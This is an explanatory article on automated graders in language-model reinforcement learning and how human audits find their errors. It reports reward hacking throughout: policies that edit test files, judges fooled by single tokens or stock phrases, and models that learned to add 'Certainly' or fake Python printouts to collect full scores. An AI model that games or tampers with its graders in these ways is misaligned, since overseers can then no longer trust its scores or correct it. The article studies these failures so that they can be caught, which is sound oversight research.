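# Human audits of automated graders in AI training: how much review catches the errors they introduce

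## How automated grading works in AI training, and where people can check it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. In a later stage, it attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This stage is a form of reinforcement learning, and a single run can use well over a hundred thousand scores. People supply few of these scores, and most come from automated graders, which may be short programs, sets of software tests or other AI models.

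Automated graders make mistakes, and because the model learns whatever earns a high score, it can learn behaviour that a grader rewarded by mistake. One defence is a human audit, in which people judge afresh a sample of items that a grader has already scored, using the standard the developer wanted the grader to apply. How many items they need to read depends on the error they are looking for and on how the grading works.

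### One step of training

Researchers call the model being trained the "policy", and one attempt at a task a "rollout" or "episode". Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes the simplest version of the training loop. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, the responses are ranked, and the policy is trained on only the best, as if it were a reference answer.

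Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, learns from the failures as well. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, give its central formula. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is:

advantage of a rollout = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the task is a sum whose answer is 12, and the policy attempts it eight times. Three rollouts end in 12 and score 1, and the other five score 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of the three correct rollouts a little more probable and the text of the five wrong ones a little less. If all eight rollouts had earned the same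 score, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

The formula has no independent check on whether an answer is right. If the grader wrongly passed one of the five failures, that rollout's advantage would rise from −0.77 to +1, and the program would reinforce it as strongly as the correct ones.

### Rules, tests, reward models and AI judges

The simplest grader is a rule that compares a response with a reference answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes such rules in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model for reasoning tasks. The model being trained had to put its final answer to a maths problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find and check it. A separate rule, given equal weight, rewarded correct formatting. If the reference answer is 1/2, a response with 1/2 in the box scores 1, but a rule that compares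 characters may well give 0 to a response with 0.5, although the two numbers are equal.

For programming tasks, the usual grader is a test suite, which runs the policy's code on chosen inputs. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, two tests might check that the list 3, 9, 2 gives 9 and that the list 5 gives 5. A program that starts from zero and keeps any larger number it meets passes both tests but fails on a list of negative numbers, which neither test covers. Rules and test suites are both verifiers, graders that decide whether an answer is correct, usually with a yes or no. A language model can also serve as a verifier when it compares a response with a reference.

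Many tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have better and worse responses but no single right answer that a program can look up. These responses can be graded by a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give any new response a single numerical score. It might give a short, warm letter 1.8 and a stiff one 0.3, without explaining either score.

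An AI judge is a language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade another model's output, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria with weights. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training models to write research reports, uses a typical formula in which the judge scores each criterion and the rubric score is the weighted average. For example, a rubric for a medical question about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner might give weight 3 to a warning about bleeding, 2 to advice to ask a pharmacist and 1 to plain language. A response that has the warning and the plain language but not the advice scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. Rubrics let developers train on open-ended tasks where nobody can verify an answer mechanically. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, which here is the judge. Training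 also depends on the rubric, because even a perfect judge gives bad scores if the criteria are bad.

### From human ratings to AI feedback

Human raters used to provide the signal, though even then they saw little of what the model did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and a model of their preferences scored the rest. Developers of language models adopted the same method, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback. People find it easier to pick the better response than to write a good one, Patel observes, but picking is still manual work, and a preference model trained on an initial batch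 of choices can take over from them.

The next step was to have an AI model make the choices too. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* for judgments about which response was less harmful. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English, one of which asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The policy wrote two responses to each prompt. A second language model then read the conversation, both responses and one randomly drawn principle, and chose between (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to the two letters became the label. The researchers collected 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture to serve as the grader in reinforcement learning. AI labels made up about 57% of the grader's training data.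 People wrote the principles, made the helpfulness choices and compared the finished models. Bai and colleagues said they aimed to make human supervision more efficient, not remove it, and acknowledged that further automation might obscure how a system reaches its decisions.

DeepSeek's reports show how grading methods have changed. In early 2025 the company graded reasoning tasks with rules instead of neural reward models, which it had found prone to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses rules and test cases for easily checked tasks. For everything else, it replaces the conventional reward model, which would have needed extensive human annotation, with rubrics and an AI judge. The judge is the policy itself, so reinforcement learning improves the same network at both writing responses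 and grading them. The company reports that this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and that the scoring is highly robust. An outside audit could test the robustness claim, which is the company's assessment of its own grader.

People can also be absent from the training of the grader itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on scores from other models. Several leading models scored each sample response against the rubric, and the grader was trained to match the median score. If most of those models shared an error, the median would include it and the new grader would learn it as correct.

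Cost explains much of the shift to automated grading. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) notes that expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, and that as models approach human ability in a field, human feedback may stop carrying enough information to improve them. If that second reason holds, it also limits what a human audit can find in those fields, though less so for the many grading errors that a competent person can recognise given time.

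### False positives and false negatives

A grader with a yes-or-no verdict can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a bad output that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. Here is an invented set of 100 graded answers, after a careful person has marked each one again:

| | Answer is correct | Answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 51 (true positives) | 4 (false positives) | 55 |
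| Grader rejects | 9 (false negatives) | 36 (true negatives) | 45 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The grader made 13 errors on 100 answers, but that total combines two kinds of error. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, which here is 4 of 40, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects, here 9 of 60, or 15%. Of the 55 answers that the grader accepted and the training program will reinforce, 4 are wrong, or about 7%. An auditor who reads only accepted answers can estimate that 7% but will miss the nine correct answers that the grader rejected.

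The columns of the table depend on a reference label, the judgement that counts as correct when somebody checks a grader. The label usually comes from a person, who can make mistakes. It also depends on what the developer wants. If the aim is sound reasoning as well as a correct result, a right answer that the policy reached through faulty steps is a false positive, even though it matches the answer key. Reward models and rubric judges give scores on a scale, so an auditor has to either choose a passing mark first or check whether the grader ranked pairs of responses in the right order.

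### The quantity of grading

Filling in such a table for every answer is impractical, even in a modest experiment. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of training with rubrics, the setups that used an AI judge during training graded 512 responses at every step. In the writing and dialogue domains, one method went through its whole training set in about 296 steps, which makes roughly 150,000 graded responses for one run in one domain. At five minutes each, a person would need about 12,600 hours to check them, or more than six years of full-time work. Five minutes is not much time for a response that could run to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), or roughly 6,000 words.

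Commercial training is much larger. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a computing cluster that manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, each an isolated environment where a model can run code or use tools during training and testing. It also describes reinforcement learning on sequences of up to a million tokens. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about fifty hours to read one rollout of that length.

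### Where the idea of sampling came from

Dario Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and called it scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants a result that would please someone who inspected it for a few hours, but nobody can spend that long on every training attempt. Training therefore relies on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug.

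One framework the paper proposes is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. The visible episodes may be a random subset, or the agent may request the ones from which it would learn most. An agent that ignored the other episodes would learn very slowly, so it needs to find proxies that predict the true reward and learn when they are reliable. An automated grader is one such proxy. The 2016 framework uses the scarce true rewards to train the agent. Human judgements are also scarce in an audit, where they test the grader, but a developer can use the same judgements for both purposes.

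Paul Christiano co-authored the 2016 paper, and his informal essay lay behind this part of it. He had also worked on a more radical version. *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. With a small probability, "say 0.001%", it consults a person, whose answer may arrive long after the decision. Otherwise it acts on a prediction of what the person would have replied. One person could then oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day. At 0.001%, however, the run of 150,000 responses above would get only one or two human checks. Christiano could consider so small a fraction because he assumed a system that already predicts human judgement well, whereas an audit has to establish whether a given grader does so.

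A companion post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the coin matters. The system acts on each case before anyone chooses which ones a person will label, and it cannot foresee that choice. The checked cases therefore cannot differ noticeably from the unchecked ones, so good behaviour on the checked cases is evidence of good behaviour on the rest. Christiano expected less demanding arrangements to be enough in most practical settings. Even so, an audit sample that someone fixes in advance or picks for convenience does not guarantee that the checked and unchecked cases are alike.

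The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) stays close to the original, defining it as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth. *Safetywashing* (2024) instead describes an area concerned with superhuman systems whose actions human evaluators do not fully understand. Auditing a grader mainly involves the older problem, in which a person could judge any single item correctly but there are far too many to review them all.

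### Grading, auditing and checking the wiring

People can take part in this system in three places. They can grade outputs themselves, as the raters whose judgments train a reward model do. They can check the graders, as a human audit does; "meta-oversight" is a convenient name for this, though not an established one. Or they can check the code that collects a rollout, extracts the answer, passes it to the grader and returns the score to the training program.

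Auditors can easily miss a fault in the code that passes responses to a grader, or mistake it for a bad grader. Suppose the code cuts every response off after 4,000 words before sending it to an AI judge, and a longer response has its required safety warning in the last paragraph. The judge marks the warning as missing. An auditor who reads the same shortened text will record the verdict as correct, while one who reads the full response will record a false negative and may blame the judge. To find the cause, someone has to compare the original response with the text the judge received.

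Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop: wrong or incomplete reference answers, the extraction of answers and configuration of the verifier, the checker or judge itself, and access that lets the policy alter the verifier or its surroundings. Auditing verdicts is best suited to finding errors made by the checker or judge. It can also expose wrong reference answers, but only if auditors solve the problems themselves, since auditors who mark from the same faulty key will repeat its errors. Tampering by the policy is harder to detect from graded items alone. For example, a policy that can edit the test file may rewrite a failing test so that it passes, and an auditor who receives only the finished program and a report of passed tests will see no sign of the edit. The record of which files changed during the rollout would show it.

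## What automated graders get wrong

The direction of a grader's errors is easier to predict than their number. Rule checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, test suites by accepting wrong programs, and AI judges by accepting bad responses. Each pattern has exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that what a checker tests and who built it matter more than its type. Published error rates are hard to compare because studies divide by different totals. Several studies used AI models rather than people to determine which verdicts were wrong.

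### Wrong reference answers

A grader can compare answers perfectly and still give wrong scores if the answer key is wrong. Suppose the key gives 14 for a problem whose answer is 12. The grader will reject every correct response and accept any response that answers 14.

Faulty answer keys are common in widely used data. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which marks individual steps of mathematical solutions as right or wrong. Keys can also be incomplete. Zhu and Kang set out to build a set of wrong labels from answers that a model had apparently got wrong, but 16.4% of the labels were correct because the key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

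Even software that checks formal proofs depends on a reference. The Lean proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

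### Answer extraction and configuration

A rule checker has to find the final answer in a response, strip the formatting and interpret what remains before it can compare anything. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested these steps in four widely used checker set-ups by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Because every rewrite was correct by construction, the study didn't need people or AI models to identify false negatives. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites that fell within their stated scope. Two of the set-ups were configurations of the same software library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

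Most of these failures had trivial causes. In the library's default configuration for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures. This configuration could accept an expression and reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Another configuration returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but was right about all the others. If a training program scores a missing verdict as 0, it has the same effect on the policy as an ordinary rejection.

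Real responses contain these variations in different proportions, so 53.8% is not an estimate of that checker's accuracy in training. The experiment shows how much results depend on settings that researchers seldom report. Gupta and Joshi note that the method of extracting answers alone can change scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. These faults are also among the easiest for a human auditor to recognise, because anyone who reads a few rejected answers will notice that they differ from the key only by a full stop.

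### Rule checkers

Results on real model output confirm that rule checkers err towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi report that in mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers contain more words and units, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers.

The largest count comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a small reasoning model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept 226,000 answers that followed the required format but that a common rule checker had rejected. Two AI models then marked these answers again and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The most frequent cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and in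 notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

This 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, whereas a false negative rate is the share of correct answers that were rejected. In the invented table in the previous section, 9 of the 45 rejected answers were correct, which is 20%, while the false negative rate was 15%. The abstract of *TinyV* blurs the difference by applying the figure to model responses in general. People checked only 200 of the answers that the two models had called correct, and agreed with 199. That is good evidence that the models rarely credited a wrong answer, but it doesn't show how many correct answers they missed among the other 139,000 rejections.

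Rule checkers can also accept wrong answers, sometimes in a predictable pattern. One checker set-up that Xin tested allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one. The checker rejected all 1,081 whose correct value was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it. Researchers call this a systematic error because it depends on a feature of the item, here the size of the number. A random error doesn't depend on such features once the true quality of the output is fixed. The overall error rate of 16% describes this checker badly, because an audit would miss the error on problems with small answers but find it immediately on problems with large ones.

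A rule-based grader can also test the wrong property. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which the model should find a general rule that explains some labelled examples, but the grader checks only whether the labels come out right. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

### Test suites

Test suites miss faults that appear only on untested inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9% when researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests. A larger suite can also reject correct programs. The original tests of MBPP, a similar problem set, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of such programs were wrong.

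The best-studied test suites belong to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software. A model writes a patch, or code change, to fix each bug, and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked an AI model to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran them and compared their behaviour with the reference fix. On 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently. An earlier version reported 28.6%, but that included three tasks where the only passing patches were the reference fix itself. With a stronger model writing the patches, the figure rose to 57.8%.

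Both numbers depend on what counts as wrong, because a patch can differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. If only differences on a case described in the bug report count, they fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. Both numbers also measure what a deliberate attacker who had seen part of the reference fix can get past the tests. An ordinary policy may submit such patches much less often.

OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark looked for the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. Tests written for one fix can require details that the task never mentions. If a bug report asks for an error message when a file is missing, a test may require the exact wording that the original programmer chose. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had selected those tasks because models often failed them, so the rate does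 not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, and those alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The benchmark thus has a serious problem both with accepting wrong solutions and with rejecting correct ones, so the usual description of test suites as too lenient is incomplete.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended using a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. That recommendation lasted only until July, when OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The tasks came from real software projects, and many were too strict, too vague or misleading as a result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

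Rajan reports that the benchmark's maintainers then fixed or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, more than twice the share that OpenAI had called broken, and that this took 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes per task changed. Rajan then tried to get wrong patches accepted on 100 tasks from the repaired version, and succeeded on 23.

### From benchmarks to training data

Developers use these benchmarks to compare finished models, so a bad test makes a score wrong, but the same test used in training would change what the model learns. Many training environments for programming have the same design as SWE-bench, with a real code base, a description of a bug and a set of tests, so they very likely contain the same kinds of error. The percentages from the benchmark audits do not apply to them, however, because the auditors chose hard tasks or wrote patches intended to cheat.

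Rajan therefore examined patches that AI agents had written in the normal course of their work and that had passed their tests. Three of the collections below are training data, where the tests acted as the reward. The last is a set of entries on a public leaderboard.

| Collection | Passing patches checked | Judged to be wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (training) | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym (training) | 485 | 5.4% |
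| Open-SWE-Traces (training) | 384 | 2.3% |
| DeepSWE (leaderboard) | 1,344 | 0.9% |

One rewarded patch in R2E-Gym sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, even though the relevant setting was meant to prevent that. The figures for SWE-smith and R2E-Gym cover only patches that differed from the reference fix, so the share among all rewarded patches is slightly lower. But Rajan regards the counts as lower bounds because the checks ran each patch on only a few inputs.

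The main weakness is that AI models made every judgement about whether a difference meant the fix was wrong. For SWE-smith, two model reviews agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and 10.5% were called wrong by at least one. The reviews covered only 169 patches, those that behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the task. At half an hour each, a programmer could read them all in about two weeks, which would replace the models' conflicting judgements with a usable estimate.

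Automatically written tests tend to have the opposite fault and reject correct solutions. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 rejected it. Some tried to load code from the wrong place, and others required the reverse of what the documentation described. A developer who adds such tests without running them on a known good solution will replace false positives with false negatives.

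### AI judges

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how many errors a rule checker and an AI judge made when grading a small model's answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The rule checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

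Gupta and Joshi cite the judge's results as 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Those are shares of all 500 answers, so the error rates as defined in the previous section must be higher. The 81 false negatives were correct answers, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the 168 false positives are at least 40% of those. By the same reasoning, the false negative rate was at least 24%. The two rates cannot both be at their minimum, because the minimums assume different numbers of correct answers. Whatever the number of correct answers, the two rates add up to at least 96%. They would add up to about 100% for a grader that tossed a coin, so this judge's verdicts carried almost no information about whether an answer was right.

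This was one judge reading one model's answers, and other judges do much better, but its kind of mistake is not unusual. One problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on up to −100, and the correct answer is −50. The response copied the sum incorrectly and then printed a long series of empty answer boxes, and the judge accepted it.

Judges can even approve a response that consists of a single symbol, such as a colon. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* by Zhao and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite for this finding, tested single symbols and stock opening phrases in place of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. All four models date from 2024. Newer models may make this error less often, but larger judges did not reliably do so.

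A likely explanation is that an AI judge has no separate step for checking whether a response contains an answer, whereas a rule checker returns 0 if it finds none. The judge predicts a verdict from the question, the reference and the response, and that prediction can follow a superficial cue, such as a phrase that often begins a careful solution, even when there is no answer to compare. A human auditor would spot the error in seconds if the sample included such a response.

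Rubric judges also lean towards acceptance, though less dramatically. When one weak judge was compared with a panel of leading AI models, its false positives came to 10.3% on medical rubrics and 19.8% on scientific ones, and its false negatives came to 6.8% and 4.4%. These figures leave out any errors the judge shared with the panel. On difficult rubric items, judges vary widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of 18 judges whose accuracy, averaged over met and unmet criteria, ranged from about 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

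Some learned graders are too strict. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted solutions, which may be easier to recognise than a policy's natural mistakes.

Judges that compare responses or rate their quality can have further biases. Cai and colleagues list position bias, in which the judge favours a response because of its place in the prompt, among the known weaknesses of AI judges. A judge may also have a length bias, preferring the longer of two equally good responses, or prefer text from models similar to itself. An auditor can detect position bias without reading the responses by swapping their order and checking whether the judge's preference changes. The other two biases are harder to isolate because a longer answer may be more complete and a similar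 model may have written the better one, so the auditor needs independent judgements of quality to compare with the judge's.

Wording can affect an automated grader's score as much as content does. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, a policy trained against a grader of reasoning steps earned steadily higher scores, but 43% of the gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses. Nearly all the other error rates for judges, rules and tests come from fixed sets of outputs, and they can change as a policy learns to write differently.

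### Access to the grader

Tampering differs from the other errors because its frequency depends on the policy's permissions as well as the grader's quality. A policy without write access to the test files or the stored score cannot tamper with them, even if the tests are weak. Tampering also produces mainly false positives, because training reinforces only alterations that raise the score.

Measurements suggest that careful engineering can close most of these openings. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models, using software tools on a benchmark graded by scripts, exploited the graders in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Stricter environments reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Rajan had a model attack the grading machinery of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks. The model found one way around a proof checker, but no other attack on the test runner, the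 reward file or the stored outputs succeeded.

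## How one training run magnifies or absorbs grader errors

How much a grader's errors harm training depends less on how often they occur than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. If the errors are random, correct answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, so the policy still improves, usually more slowly. But if the grader accepts every answer that has some recognisable feature, the policy can earn full marks by adding that feature without solving the task.

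### What random errors do to the training signal

Let a be the grader's false positive rate and b its false negative rate. Suppose the errors are random, so that every wrong answer has the same chance a of passing and every correct answer has the same chance b of failing. A wrong answer then scores a on average, and a correct answer scores 1 − b. Cai and colleagues put both cases into one formula, in which the true score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

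expected score = a + (1 − a − b) × true score

The first term, a, is the same for every rollout, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. This leaves the true difference between rollouts multiplied by 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

Gupta and Joshi give a = 0.336 and b = 0.162 for the AI judge that graded 500 competition answers, which makes J about 0.50. The group of eight rollouts from the first section had three correct and five wrong. A perfect grader puts the correct rollouts 0.625 above the group's mean and the wrong ones 0.375 below it. With this judge, the correct rollouts score 0.838 on average, the wrong ones 0.336, and the whole group 0.524, so the correct rollouts are 0.314 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.188 below. Both distances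 are about half what they were, so the average update has the same direction and about half the size.

But this judge's error rates, calculated properly, add up to at least 96%, as the previous section explained, so its J is at most about 0.04. A developer who relied on the published figures would expect training at half strength but get almost no signal.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is then J ÷ σ. When a group has plenty of both kinds, the division barely changes the effect of grader errors, but it makes random errors weaken the signal most on problems the policy rarely solves. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, σ is only 0.22 with a perfect grader, and dividing by it magnifies each rare success. False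 positives make the scores vary much more. With a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, σ rises to 0.48, and the gap falls to 23% of its error-free size, compared with 50% without the division.

### When J is above, at or below zero

Rad and colleagues also worked out what happens over a whole run. Let p be the share of the policy's responses to a problem that are wrong. In their idealised model, p changes at this rate:

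rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Every factor except J is positive as long as the policy is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction.

If J is above zero, however small, the share of wrong responses shrinks towards zero, and grader errors affect only how long this takes. If J is exactly zero, as it is for a grader that passes 70% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, training doesn't consistently push the policy either way. If J is below zero, the grader passes wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

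Few graders are that bad overall, but J can be negative on a single problem with a wrong answer key, even if its average over the training set is high.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python programming tasks with different amounts of injected error. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But J did not fully predict performance, because the type of error also mattered. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 after error-free training.

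Both noisy runs ended lower than the clean one, although the theory predicts that they would eventually catch up. One reason is that training runs are finite, so a noisy run can end before it catches up. In the idealised model, the share of wrong responses falls in inverse proportion to the square of training time if the grader has no false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to training time if it has any. With false negatives, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore takes ten times as long, instead of about three times, and few developers would pay for that.

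### How much random error training has tolerated

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate grader errors is in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the scores on a random 40% of them, so that correct answers scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. Although this lowered J to 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every score was right. Training failed when they reversed the scores on 50% of the problems, which makes J zero.

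Gupta and Joshi also report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of scores were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. They report no other model collapsing at that error rate, but this one case shows that a positive J does not guarantee improvement for every policy.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, repeated the exercise on short Python problems with Qwen3 8B. Reversing the scores of up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than 1 point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2. At 40%, the best score of each run was 8 points lower on average, and at 50% it was 30 points lower. Despite the paper's title, the researchers claim no general threshold. They evaluated the models on only 90 problems, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

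In both experiments, an error reversed the scores of every rollout for a question, which is a mild form of noise. Reversing a whole group's scores exactly reverses its advantages, so if this happens to 30% of groups, their updates cancel those of another 30% on average, and the average update keeps its direction and 40% of its size. Errors on individual rollouts instead change the comparisons within a group. Lv and colleagues argued that such errors would do even less harm, but Plesner and colleagues found that they did more: at an error rate of 10%, they lowered two models' results by 3 to 5 points, compared with 1 point or less for whole-group reversals. Most of those comparisons rest on one or two runs, and the two teams used different tasks and training methods, so the disagreement is not settled.

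Under other training conditions, random errors can do substantial harm. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a fixed training budget and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of updates, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. In another study, uncorrected errors in maths training reduced a small Llama model's score on science questions from 73.9 to 43.9, a loss that a developer tracking only maths would have missed.

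There is also reason to distrust some of the reassuring results. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained 15.8 points on MATH-500 when its scores were assigned at random. A random score has J = 0 and contains no information about the answer. Other popular open models did not benefit. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi note that it can complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from memory when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. If almost any training brings out what a model has memorised, its improvement under a bad grader is poor evidence that the grader was good enough.

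### A controlled test of systematic errors

All these experiments injected errors regardless of what the response contained. Real graders tend to fail on particular features, such as an unusual format or a persuasive opening phrase. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and systematic errors.

The researchers had the models add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because an exact grader exists for this task. They could add one fault at a time to that grader and still know the model's true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, each with 64 new problems and four rollouts per problem. They then tested every trained model on 500 fresh problems, of which Qwen had answered 20.6% correctly before training and OLMo 16.2%.

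| Fault in the grader | Qwen, final accuracy | OLMo, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
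| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

With random errors or systematic false negatives, the policy mostly learned more slowly but ended close to the result of error-free training. The main exception was OLMo under 50% random false negatives. Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the grader accepted near misses or the word "Certainly", accuracy rose for a while and then plateaued well short of the error-free result. When it accepted "python", accuracy collapsed, leaving both models much worse than before training.

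A plateau occurs because GRPO and its variants compare scores within a group of rollouts. With the near-miss fault, the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all rollouts in a group then scored 1, so their advantages were zero and training had no signal to change the policy. Its arithmetic accuracy stayed roughly where it was when the scores saturated.

The two trigger words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering, which training reinforced along with the word the grader rewarded. The model trained on "Certainly" put the word at the start of its response and then mostly did the sum properly. The model trained on "python" wrote lines that looked like Python code, followed by an invented printout, and gave the number in the printout as its answer. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

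Even extreme false negatives did not stop the policy from learning. In one variant, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language-identification software. Both then improved at arithmetic. Their accuracy curves show only a delay, but a developer would probably consider the switch to Chinese harmful. False negatives can also block learning altogether if a grader rejects every answer in some subject, because the policy gets no signal there and cannot work around the fault.

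### Which triggers cause a collapse

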